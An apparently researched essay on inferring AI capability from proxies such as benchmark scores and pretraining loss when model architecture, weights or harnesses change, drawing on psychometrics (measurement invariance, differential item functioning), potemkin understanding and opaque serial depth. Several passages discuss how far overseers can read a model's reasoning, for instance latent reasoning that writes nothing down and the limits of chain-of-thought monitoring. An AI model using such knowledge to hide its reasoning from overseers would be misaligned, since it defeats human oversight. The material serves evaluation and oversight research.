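# Estimating AI capability from indirect behavioural proxies when internal structure changes

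## Capability, proxies and internal structure

Estimating the capability of an artificial-intelligence system means working out what the system can do. Developers want to know this before they release a model, and governments want to know it when they suspect that a model could help somebody write malware or design a pathogen. Measuring an ability directly is often too expensive, so evaluators use a proxy, such as a score on exam questions, and infer the ability from what earlier models with similar scores could usually do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply. Their developers keep changing how they work internally, and the relation between score and ability may not hold after such a change.

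### What a system can do and what it did

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model for 347 × 286 and allows only a number in reply. The model answers 98,642, which is wrong. She asks again and lets it write out its working. It produces the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, adds them, and gets 99,242, which is right. The model's *performance*, meaning what a system does on a given test under given conditions, changed between the two attempts even though nothing inside the model did. Its *capability* is what it can do under the best conditions an evaluator could reasonably arrange, and by that standard it could already multiply when it gave the wrong answer.

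In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare such a model to a student who fails a sum in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper. They use "competence", an older term from linguistics, for the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. The definition above adds "reasonably" because evaluators have limited resources. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Researchers widely accept that a good score may overstate a model's ability, but far fewer question whether a bad score proves that the ability is missing.

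It is hard to decide how much help is reasonable when testing a model. This help, usually called *elicitation*, is the prompting, tools, sampling or extra training that an evaluator uses to bring out what the model can do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need explicit training to acquire. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because evaluators often allow some extra training too. A short course of training might uncover an existing skill or add a new one, and the two can look alike from the outside.

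A definition of capability can also be too generous. If success under some set of conditions were enough, an evaluator could always arrange conditions that give the answer away. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a model told to output 57 whatever it is asked. When asked for 23 + 34, it outputs 57, but this is no evidence that it can do arithmetic. They propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they stay agnostic on whether a model is an agent. The reliability requirement rules out lucky successes, such as a correct proof printed by a program that picks words at random.

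The same caution applies to failures. A model may miss an item because the wording was ambiguous or the marking software misread its reply, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls an isolated failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The paper defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This definition is easy to work with, but it can lead evaluators to mistake a restriction of the test for a limit of the model. For example, a model that had to answer at once might consistently get long multiplications wrong, even if it could solve them when given room for working.

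### Proxies, direct tests and calibration

A *proxy* is an observable quantity that an evaluator uses to estimate a capability but that is distinct from it. A *direct test* has a system perform the task of interest under conditions close to real use. A *calibration* is the relation between proxy values and direct test results, fitted for a stated set of systems.

Take an evaluator who wants to know whether models can repair faults in a company's software. She has ten models. Each has sat a multiple-choice programming exam, which costs very little, and each has attempted fifty real repairs, which took engineers weeks to set up and check. She plots repairs against exam scores and draws a curve through the ten points. When an eleventh model appears she gives it only the exam and reads the rest off the curve. In symbols,

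$$\hat{c} = g_S(x)$$

where $x$ is the exam score, $\hat{c}$ the estimated capability, and $g_S$ the curve. The subscript is the part to watch: $S$ is the set of ten systems that produced the curve, and the eleventh is not in it.

Directness is a matter of degree. The fifty repairs are also observations of behaviour, from which the evaluator infers what the model would do on the fifty-first. They are better evidence than the exam because they show the kind of behaviour she cares about. Other tests fall between the two, such as repairing old faults with known fixes, or live faults in a copy of the software where no customer will notice a mistake. Harding and Sharadin use the psychologists' term *ecological validity* for the likeness between the test and the setting in which people will use the model. Their example is a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. If people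 will use it mostly on reviews of romantic comedies, a good test contains many of those reviews.

Some abilities are almost impossible to test directly. Having a model design a new pathogen would be a dangerous way to check whether it can, and nobody can write the answer key for a scientific discovery in advance. In such cases, evaluators may have only the proxy, and they have to calibrate it using neighbouring tasks.

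In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the logic of benchmark inference as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. Measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. Inferring a model's expected error on new items of the same sort from its average error on the test items requires assumptions only about the test: the items must be numerous, drawn independently from one source, and independent of the model, so that it has not trained on them. Internal structure first matters when we infer performance on repairs from exam scores, because $A$ must then include the assumption that the two are related in the eleventh model as they were in the first ten.

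The table lists common proxies, with training compute added for comparison. Compute measures what went into the model, not how it behaves.

| Proxy | What the evaluator observes | What people take it to indicate | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The model's average error in predicting the next token of text | General ability on tasks that draw on text | Very little, given access to the model's probabilities |
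| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of problems the model solves | Ability in the field the problems come from | Little per run; building a good set of problems is expensive |
| Composite index | Scores on many benchmarks, merged by a statistical fit into one number | General ability, on one scale for many models | Little arithmetic, but many models must have sat overlapping tests |
| Time horizon | Successes and failures on tasks that skilled people have done against the clock | The length of job, in skilled-human time, that the system completes with a stated probability | A lot: paid experts and long runs |
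| Answers without written reasoning | Accuracy when the model must reply at once | How much the model can work out where no overseer can read it | Little, if the evaluator can switch the reasoning off |
| The model's own report | What the model outputs when someone asks what it can do | Its abilities, or its knowledge of them | Next to nothing |
| Training compute (not behavioural) | The number of arithmetic operations the developer spent on training | Rough general ability, before any test | No test at all, but someone must disclose or estimate the figure |

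Pretraining loss needs a word more. A *token* is a word or piece of a word. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that in fact comes next at position $i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and its *perplexity* is $e^L$. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. No task appears anywhere in the formula. That is why the number is so cheap, and also why it takes a calibration to turn it into a statement about what the model can do.

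The model's own report is the weakest proxy in the table. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also treats self-reports as weak evidence. A language model learns from text in which people describe themselves and other machines, so it can fluently describe abilities it lacks.

### How a transformer produces text

Researchers developed nearly all these proxies on models with one design, the *transformer*. It first cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers that also records its position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has twelve or more depending on the version. Each layer has two main steps. The first, called attention, compares a token with the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix in information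 from the earlier tokens. In the second, a small network reworks each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

A model's *architecture* is the number, type and order of its layers. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does with its input. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The mixing proportions in attention, sometimes also called weights, are different because the model computes them afresh for each text.

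Within one pass, information only moves up the stack. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a result from a late layer can therefore get back to an early layer only as a token written into the text. So a calculation with more successive steps than the stack has room for must be partly written out. That written working is the *chain of thought*, and it explains the two answers to 347 × 286. In the first attempt, the model had one pass through the stack before it had to begin its answer, while in the second it could write down 69,400 and then read it back.

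*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that an evaluator can look for a model's linguistic competence in the probabilities it assigns to sentences and for its performance in its answers to prompts. A model might give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" and still pick the wrong one when asked which is better English. An evaluator who sees only the answers would miss that the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

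Evaluators also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function, which maps a list of tokens to a list of scores, as the model, and treat sampling rules, prompts and the rest as background conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues study agents, which are language models that take actions and respond to the results. They define the system as the model plus its *harness*, the software that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of progress. Either choice is defensible, but bare models and models in harnesses need separate calibrations, and an evaluator has to know which one she is using.

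### Four kinds of change

The evaluator's eleventh model can differ from the ten used to fit her curve in four ways, and each could weaken a different link in her inference from proxy to capability.

A new model may have a different architecture from earlier ones. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, and a looped transformer passes its input through the same layers several times before it answers. Such changes most threaten the link between pretraining loss and ability, because two designs could predict text equally well through different computations and might still differ in other skills. Training compute also becomes a less reliable proxy, because the same amount of arithmetic may produce more ability in one design than in another. For some designs, a comparable pretraining loss is hard even to obtain. DiffusionGemma,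 which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares with the ordinary Gemma 4 transformers, is a text-diffusion model that works on a block of tokens together over as many as 48 steps. Models of this type typically learn to restore damaged text, so their training error measures performance on a different task from the one used to relate loss to ability in earlier models.

A model's weights can also change while its architecture stays the same. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on chosen material. *Compression* makes a model smaller, for instance by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them. *Distillation* trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. These changes can make a benchmark score a less reliable guide to wider ability. A distilled model can learn to give the answers a benchmark rewards without acquiring the wider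 abilities that accompanied those answers in the original. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) do not, for their own purposes, count a shallower model as equivalent to a deeper one merely because the two match on benchmarks. A score can also understate ability, since fine-tuning may teach a model to refuse certain requests that it can still fulfil.

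Developers can change how a model runs without changing its weights, for example by letting it write ten thousand tokens of reasoning instead of a hundred. Pretraining loss doesn't register this change, because it is measured without giving the model room to reason before each prediction, so the same loss may correspond to two quite different sets of abilities. *Latent reasoning* is a harder case, because the model carries its reasoning from step to step as numbers and writes nothing down. COCONUT, one such scheme, feeds the numerical state from the model's last layer directly back into the first, with no token in between. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats its internal steps as often as the user likes. They show it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the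 model favours "jars" for the blank, and after more it favours "glow sticks".

Latent reasoning makes accuracy on answers given without written reasoning a less reliable proxy for capability. In an ordinary transformer, this accuracy shows roughly what the model can do in a few passes through its layers. Overseers can take some comfort from a low score, because harder reasoning would have to appear in text. Once the model can reason silently without a fixed limit, an immediate answer may involve a great deal of computation, and a low score obtained with few internal steps may be a poor guide to performance with more. Sheffield and colleagues group such schemes with architectural changes, separate from prompting and ordinary further training. This classification has some merit because latent reasoning usually requires new connections as well as new training, so it tends to involve several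 changes at once.

The last possibility is a new harness around an unchanged model. Van Duijn and colleagues mention Hanabi, a card game in which players must cooperate with partial information. Language models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably once the software around them added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. A time horizon, or any other score from a long task with tools, measures the model and harness together, so when the harness changes, last year's score no longer shows what the same model can do today. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore proposes that developers re-run their capability evaluations periodically as harnesses and post-training methods improve.

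An outside evaluator may not know which of these changes the developer has made. She has an exam score for the eleventh model and a curve fitted to ten older ones, and she needs to know whether the fitted relation holds for the new model. She would like her exam to have what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have equal expected scores, whatever group they belong to. Whether the exam has this property is a factual matter that more questions of the same kind will not settle.

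## When equal scores mean equal ability: measurement theory

Schools and employers give the same exam to people who grew up with different languages and different teaching, so psychometricians had to work out long ago when equal scores mean equal ability. Their basic model splits a score into parts:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the score and $\theta$ the ability, which nobody can observe directly. The *loading* $\lambda$ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability. The *intercept* $\tau$ is the expected score of a test-taker at the zero point of the ability scale, and $\varepsilon$ is error that averages to zero, such as the effect of lucky guesses. When a test has several parts, each part has its own intercept and loading.

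### Levels of invariance

For equal ability to give equal expected scores, $\tau$ and $\lambda$ must be the same in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, adopt a stricter definition from the psychometrician William Meredith, under which the whole distribution of scores at a given ability must match. With $F$ for the distribution and $g$ for the group,

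$$F(x \mid \theta, g) = F(x \mid \theta)$$

If one group's scores were right on average but more erratic than another's, they would meet the weaker definition but not Meredith's. In practice, researchers work through a series of levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What an evaluator may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which parts of the test depend on which abilities | Test-takers within one group |
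| Metric | The loadings as well | Sizes of gaps: ten points between two members of one group mean as much as ten points between two members of the other |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts as well | Test-takers from different groups |

An exam would fail at the configural level if its word problems measured arithmetic in one group of models and reading in another. Researchers check for this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different parts of the exam rise and fall together. They have also applied it to the benchmark scores of released models.

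Suppose the evaluator's first ten models all have architecture A, for which $\tau = 20$ and $\lambda = 10$. The eleventh has architecture B, for which $\tau = 35$ and $\lambda = 10$. Leaving out the error term, two models of ability 3 score

$$x_A = 20 + 10 \times 3 = 50 \qquad x_B = 35 + 10 \times 3 = 65$$

The evaluator has only the relation she fitted to A, so she estimates the B model's ability as $(65 - 20)/10 = 4.5$, which is 50% higher than the true value.

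Her exam still works within architecture B. B models of abilities 2, 3 and 4 score 55, 65 and 75, which puts them in the right order with the right spacing. She goes wrong when she compares across architectures, because a B model of ability 2 scores 55 while an A model of ability 3 scores 50. The extra 15 points that B models score at the same ability could come from training on many multiple-choice papers, which would have made them better at eliminating weak options but no better at repairing software.

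Now suppose the loading differs instead, and architecture C has $\tau = 20$ and $\lambda = 15$. A C model of ability 3 also scores 65, so the evaluator again reads 4.5. She overestimates every B model by 1.5 units, but her overestimate for C models grows with ability. She reads a C model of ability 1 as 1.5 and one of ability 4 as 6. The error is largest for the strongest models, which are usually the ones she is worried about. From a single score of 65, she can't tell whether the model has a different intercept, a different loading or a true ability of 4.5.

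More exam scores may not tell her either, as a line of algebra shows:

$$35 + 10\theta = 20 + 10(\theta + 1.5)$$

B models with a raised intercept produce the same scores as models with A's intercept and 1.5 more units of ability each. To tell which is the case, she needs evidence from outside the exam. If B models that score 65 repair only as many faults as A models that score 50, the intercept has moved. Pretraining loss is ambiguous in the same way when used as a proxy, so some researchers train different designs to equal loss and then test them on tasks.

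### Differential item functioning

The exam can provide more information when the shift affects only some of its questions. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right.

For items that are simply right or wrong, psychometricians replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve. In the two-parameter version of this approach, which they call item response theory, the chance of a correct answer is

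$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones. Take an item with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. A model of ability 0 has a 50% chance on it. If the same item has $b = 1$ for another family of models, an equally able member of that family has a 27% chance. One fitted curve per item can't represent this, because it implies that an abler model has the better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) therefore places models and items in a shared space and lets the distance between a model and an item affect the chance of success.

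The *Mantel-Haenszel test* is an older and simpler way to look for DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which applies the test to a safety benchmark, explains it as comparing like with like. The analyst first sorts all models into bands of similar ability, usually by their score on the whole test. Then, within each band, she compares the two groups' odds of passing one particular item. Here is an invented item with 100 models of each architecture in each band:

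| Ability band | A: pass | A: fail | B: pass | B: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

With $p$ for passes, $f$ for failures and $N_s$ for the number of models in band $s$, the test combines the bands into one odds ratio:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s p^A_s f^B_s / N_s}{\sum_s f^A_s p^B_s / N_s} = \frac{6 + 6}{16 + 16} = 0.375$$

A value of 1 would mean no DIF. Here the odds of passing are about 2.7 times as high for B models as for A models of the same ability. Comparing models within ability bands matters because B models might be better at everything, in which case more of them would pass this item even without DIF.

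The bands are also the method's weak point, because they are based on totals from the same exam. If every item were easier for B by the same amount, each B model would get a higher total, move up a band and be compared with more able A models. The odds ratios would then all be near 1. A DIF test can detect items that favour one group more than the rest of the exam does, but not a shift that all the items share.

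### An audit of MMLU

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from chemistry to law. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter curve above to 1,000 open-weight models' answers to all 14,042 test questions. They then followed the benchmark designers in dividing the questions into 3,153 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 on everything else.

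Their main result is that a question's wording predicts its difficulty differently in the two halves. They computed nine features of the wording, such as the depth of its grammar and the density of names in it. They conclude that MMLU merges two abilities, retrieving facts and reasoning, into one number. The difference is clearest for the density of names. STEM questions with more names tend to be harder, while names make practically no difference elsewhere.

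The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The nine features together account for 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Only the contrast in names remains significant under the strictest correction, and the joint test of all nine features then falls just short of the usual threshold ($p = 0.060$). When Paquin and Jain gave each model two abilities, one for the STEM half and one for the other half, the two correlated at 0.965, so a single score loses little information for most models. The exceptions include Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was well above its other ability.

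They also report that 11 of the 50 models with the best overall scores (22%) drop out of the top 50 when ranked on STEM alone. But random sets of questions as small as the STEM set displaced 14.4% of the top 50 on average, and random groups of 19 whole subjects displaced 22.4%. Much of the reshuffling therefore comes from having fewer questions.

These comparisons all use the same models and vary the kind of question. When internal structure changes, the relevant comparison is between kinds of model, which Paquin and Jain make in an appendix. They sorted models into ten ability bands and ran Mantel-Haenszel tests with the 319 Llama models as the reference group. On the usual three-grade scale, DIF was moderate or large in 42.9% of questions for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. In each family, the share was more than seven percentage points higher among STEM questions.

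Training data explains these figures at least as well as architecture does. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, but Solar has the highest figure, and its developers built it on Llama 2's own layer design. Item difficulties also change between model generations. Paquin and Jain's estimates from 99 early models correlated at 0.832 with those from 606 recent ones, when estimation error alone would have allowed about 0.967. The language of the questions can also produce shifts of a similar size. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant DIF relative to English in an average of 31.8% of MMLU items, though it counted statistically significant shifts and not graded ones, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

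If two-fifths of the questions favour one family or another, leaderboard rankings may be unreliable. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this on five benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each. They split the models into two halves so that no uploader had models in both. They used one half to find the questions with the least DIF between families, then scored the models in the other half on those questions. As a control, they drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of questions and the same mix of topics and difficulty.

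The overall order hardly changed. Rank correlations between the full benchmark and the low-DIF version ranged from 0.900 to 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families swapped places. Swaps were much more common among near ties, the pairs in this group that had been within one percentage point of each other. On MMLU, 40.7% of near ties swapped places, compared with 16.3% in the typical random subset. Three other benchmarks gave similar results, but on the fifth, WinoGrande, the low-DIF version swapped about as many near ties (33.8%) as the random subsets did (34.7%).

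No family gained on every benchmark, so the item shifts seem to largely cancel when thousands of questions are averaged. They are therefore unlikely to explain a lead of several points, but a half-point lead between families is weak evidence of a difference in ability. Zheng and Yang caution that a family label mixes architecture with training, data and the habits of uploaders. Their adjustment for ability also comes from the same benchmark answers, so it can't show whether one family has an advantage across all the questions.

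### Whether invariance can be assumed

Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators should not assume invariance. They start with psychological tests made for people. Such a test consists of questions and a model fitted to how a particular population answers them, and the model may not fit another population.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test item that asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means that open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. When they gave the test to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. They treated repeated runs of one model as a population, which they admit is open to dispute. Still, GPT-4's score on this item clearly can't mean the same thing as a person's.

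They then extend the argument to comparisons between language models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so fine-tuning a model to score ten points higher in law lifts the average as much as a 58-point rise in chemistry would. They argue that it would be absurd to say the fine-tuning on law had raised the model's general intelligence. Developers fine-tune their models to different degrees on different data, so the relation between the MMLU average and any general ability may differ from model to model.

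This argument is about where the burden of proof lies. It describes one way invariance could fail but doesn't measure how often it does. The correlation of 0.965 in the MMLU audit suggests that lopsided training has not made open-weight models' scores on the two halves of the benchmark diverge much. However, that result covers only one kind of failure, and the law example depends on training data. A change of architecture could shift the intercept for other reasons, and the argument for checking first seems to me at least as strong in that case as it is for fine-tuning.

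Sühr and colleagues concede that leaderboards are useful for ranking. They cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models' accuracies changed, but their order stayed the same. Other work they cite found such stability only among models with the same training data. This pattern matches the worked example, where the exam ranked B models correctly among themselves but not against A models. These findings give little support for using a leaderboard to rank a new design against old ones.

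Benchmark builders could reply that they never meant to measure a hidden ability. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, distinguishes two views of what a score is. On the causal view, which underlies most modern psychological testing, an ability produces the answers. On the representational view, which he thinks most benchmark builders hold without stating it, the questions are a sample of everything the skill covers, and the score is the share of the skill that the model has mastered. On this second view, a score of 65 means the same thing for any architecture, and its meaning doesn't depend on an intercept.

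The reply fails when an evaluator uses exam scores to predict software repairs, which were not in the sample. Federiakin objects that a skill such as mathematical reasoning appears in endlessly many situations, so no set of questions, however large, can be shown to cover it.

Many benchmarks define what they measure too poorly for either view to apply. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear and agreed definition, 38% reused questions from earlier benchmarks or exams, and only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. If a benchmark's builders haven't settled what $\theta$ stands for, nobody can check whether it means the same thing in two architectures.

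### Does a capability need a particular mechanism?

A more radical criticism is that a benchmark should show how a system succeeds as well as whether it does. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a test for benchmarks. The evaluator states the capability being claimed, identifies the theory of that capability the claim relies on, derives what the theory requires of a system's architecture and surroundings, and asks whether a system without the required mechanism could still pass. The benchmark fails if such a system could pass, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

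Kalaitzidis applies this to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. Their suggested measures include how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of exposure it needs to acquire language at a child's level. They draw on cybernetics, in which learning means correcting errors in real time through feedback from the environment. Kalaitzidis argues that a system with fixed weights and no recurrent connections can't learn in that sense, but with enough prior training it might reach the target in the same number of trials as one that can. He calls this failure "architectural indistinguishability". He proposes intervening on the system by cutting the feedback and checking whether the learning stops.

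If the criterion covers every conceivable system, every behavioural benchmark of this kind fails it, because some lookup table could pass any finite test. For example, a program that had stored all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers would pass any test of three-digit multiplication without calculating anything. The criterion becomes usable only when the evaluator restricts it to systems that somebody might plausibly build.

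The mechanism may not matter. If a capability is what a system can do, then the program with the stored table can multiply three-digit numbers. Someone who needs the products has no reason to object to the table, and a cyberattack does its victim the same harm even if the attacking system lacked understanding. Philosophers call this position functionalism. Kalaitzidis rejects it for claims that rest on theories that reject it. He limits his method to capability claims about mechanisms, and most claims that evaluators care about, such as whether a model can repair software, are not about mechanisms.

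The mechanism does matter for prediction. The stored table has no entry for a pair of four-digit numbers, but a program that carries out long multiplication can still multiply them. An evaluator who knew which program she had would know how far to trust the score. Kalaitzidis writes that researchers should reject his framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly novel conditions just as well, but he offers no experiment that settles this. His question is still worth asking of a new architecture, because an old calibration could fail if the architecture reaches the same scores in a new way.

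### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) address a related problem in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and add an experiment. Exams for people can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A teacher asks a pupil to define a haiku, and perhaps to write one, and concludes that the pupil understands haikus in general. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

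The paper puts this formally. Let an *interpretation* $f$ be a rule that labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, let $f^*$ be the correct one, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

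In other words, nobody with a human misunderstanding can answer all of $S$ correctly. Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of ways language models can interpret the concept. If $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, the keystone is a valid test for models too. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages in the story about Potemkin.

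They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand as people do. That is slightly too strong, because a particular exam remains valid if it exposes every misunderstanding the model has, including any that people don't share. But an examiner who doesn't know what those nonhuman misunderstandings are has no grounds for assuming that her questions expose them.

The experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define a concept and then use it in three ways: judge whether given examples fit the concept, produce an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then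 produced words that didn't rhyme where they should have.

The paper's "potemkin rate" is the rate of failure on the three tasks among concepts that a model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgements right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on the judging task to make 1 equal to chance. The 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the judgements wrong, which is still a poor result.

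A second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU correctly, writes and answers five related questions, and then grades those answers in a separate query. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The rate was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 is chance, so about 31% of the grades were off. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also wrongly approve its own mistakes. But this assumes that every error in answering or grading is a failure to understand the concept, and some may be ordinary calculation errors.

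The experiment has no measured human baseline. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, and the paper supports this only with examples of mistakes that it says no such person would make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases. There, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the labels. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with those labels. The paper does test the objection that a single definition is too small a keystone. When a model also had to answer several examples correctly before being credited with the concept, its results on further examples improved only modestly.

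The formal argument also applies when no humans are involved. $\mathcal{F}_h$ then stands for the misunderstandings found among the evaluator's ten older models, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ for those of the eleventh. Her exam worked on the ten because a model that couldn't repair software also tended to get certain questions wrong. If the new architecture leads to different mistakes, a model may pass those questions and still fail at the repairs, which appears in the score model as a higher intercept. Exam writers learned the usual human mistakes from generations of marked scripts, but evaluators may have only a few weeks of outputs from a new architecture.

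## What can be computed from the architecture before any test

An evaluator who knows a model's architecture can work some things out before the model has produced any text. One is how many steps of calculation the model could take in sequence without writing anything down, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind call *opaque serial depth*. They meant it for people who oversee models by reading their chain of thought, but it can also help the evaluator judge whether her eleventh model's immediate answers are comparable with those of the ten older ones.

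### Counting the steps

Layer counts are imprecise because "layer" has no exact meaning. For example, most designs rescale their numbers between the main steps, and it is unclear whether the rescaling counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by borrowing an idea from complexity theory.

A *circuit* breaks a calculation into simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding them or taking the larger, or transforms a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so running gates in parallel does not add to the depth. Summing eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because the additions can be done in rounds of four, two and one. Summing $n$ numbers takes a depth of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

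One example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1), sums them (depth 2) and replaces a negative result with zero (depth 1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and sums them, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

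For a network that computes the function $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the formal definition is

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the circuit that the model's own operations form. This gives an upper bound, and the true depth may be lower.

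The analyst finds the *opaque* depth by marking the points where a person could read the intermediate results and taking the longest path between one mark and the next. In an ordinary transformer every token is such a point, so the opaque depth is roughly the depth of one pass through the stack. It grows only slightly with the length of the text, even when the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

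For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds on depth run from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers, to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62. The bound therefore grows by a factor of 2.6 while the parameter count grows by a factor of 27. Text length adds little to the bound. In the smallest model it contributes $8 \log_2 T$ for $T$ tokens, or 120 at the maximum length.

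Mixture-of-experts models seem to be shallower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that computes the bound on depth from a model's code in seconds, though it overestimates the hand-worked Gemma figures by about 28%. It gives 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design that uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters on each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts design also has fewer layers (28, against 48 for Gemma) and a shorter text length (512 tokens, against about 128,000). Text length explains little of the gap, since reducing it to 512 tokens lowers the hand-worked figure for Gemma only from 8,754 to 8,626.

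The number of layers accounts for more of the gap. Experts run in parallel, so adding them increases a model's parameter count without lengthening any path, and a developer who puts parameters into experts may need fewer layers. If the mixture-of-experts design had 48 layers, its bound would rise proportionally, to about 7,000. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences between the two models, such as width.

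### Which points count as readable

The result depends heavily on where the analyst puts the marks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that no precise definition of "interpretable" exists. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
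- Virtually every token it can output there took its meaning from that pretraining, or has a plain meaning of its own, like a marker for the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different type of data.

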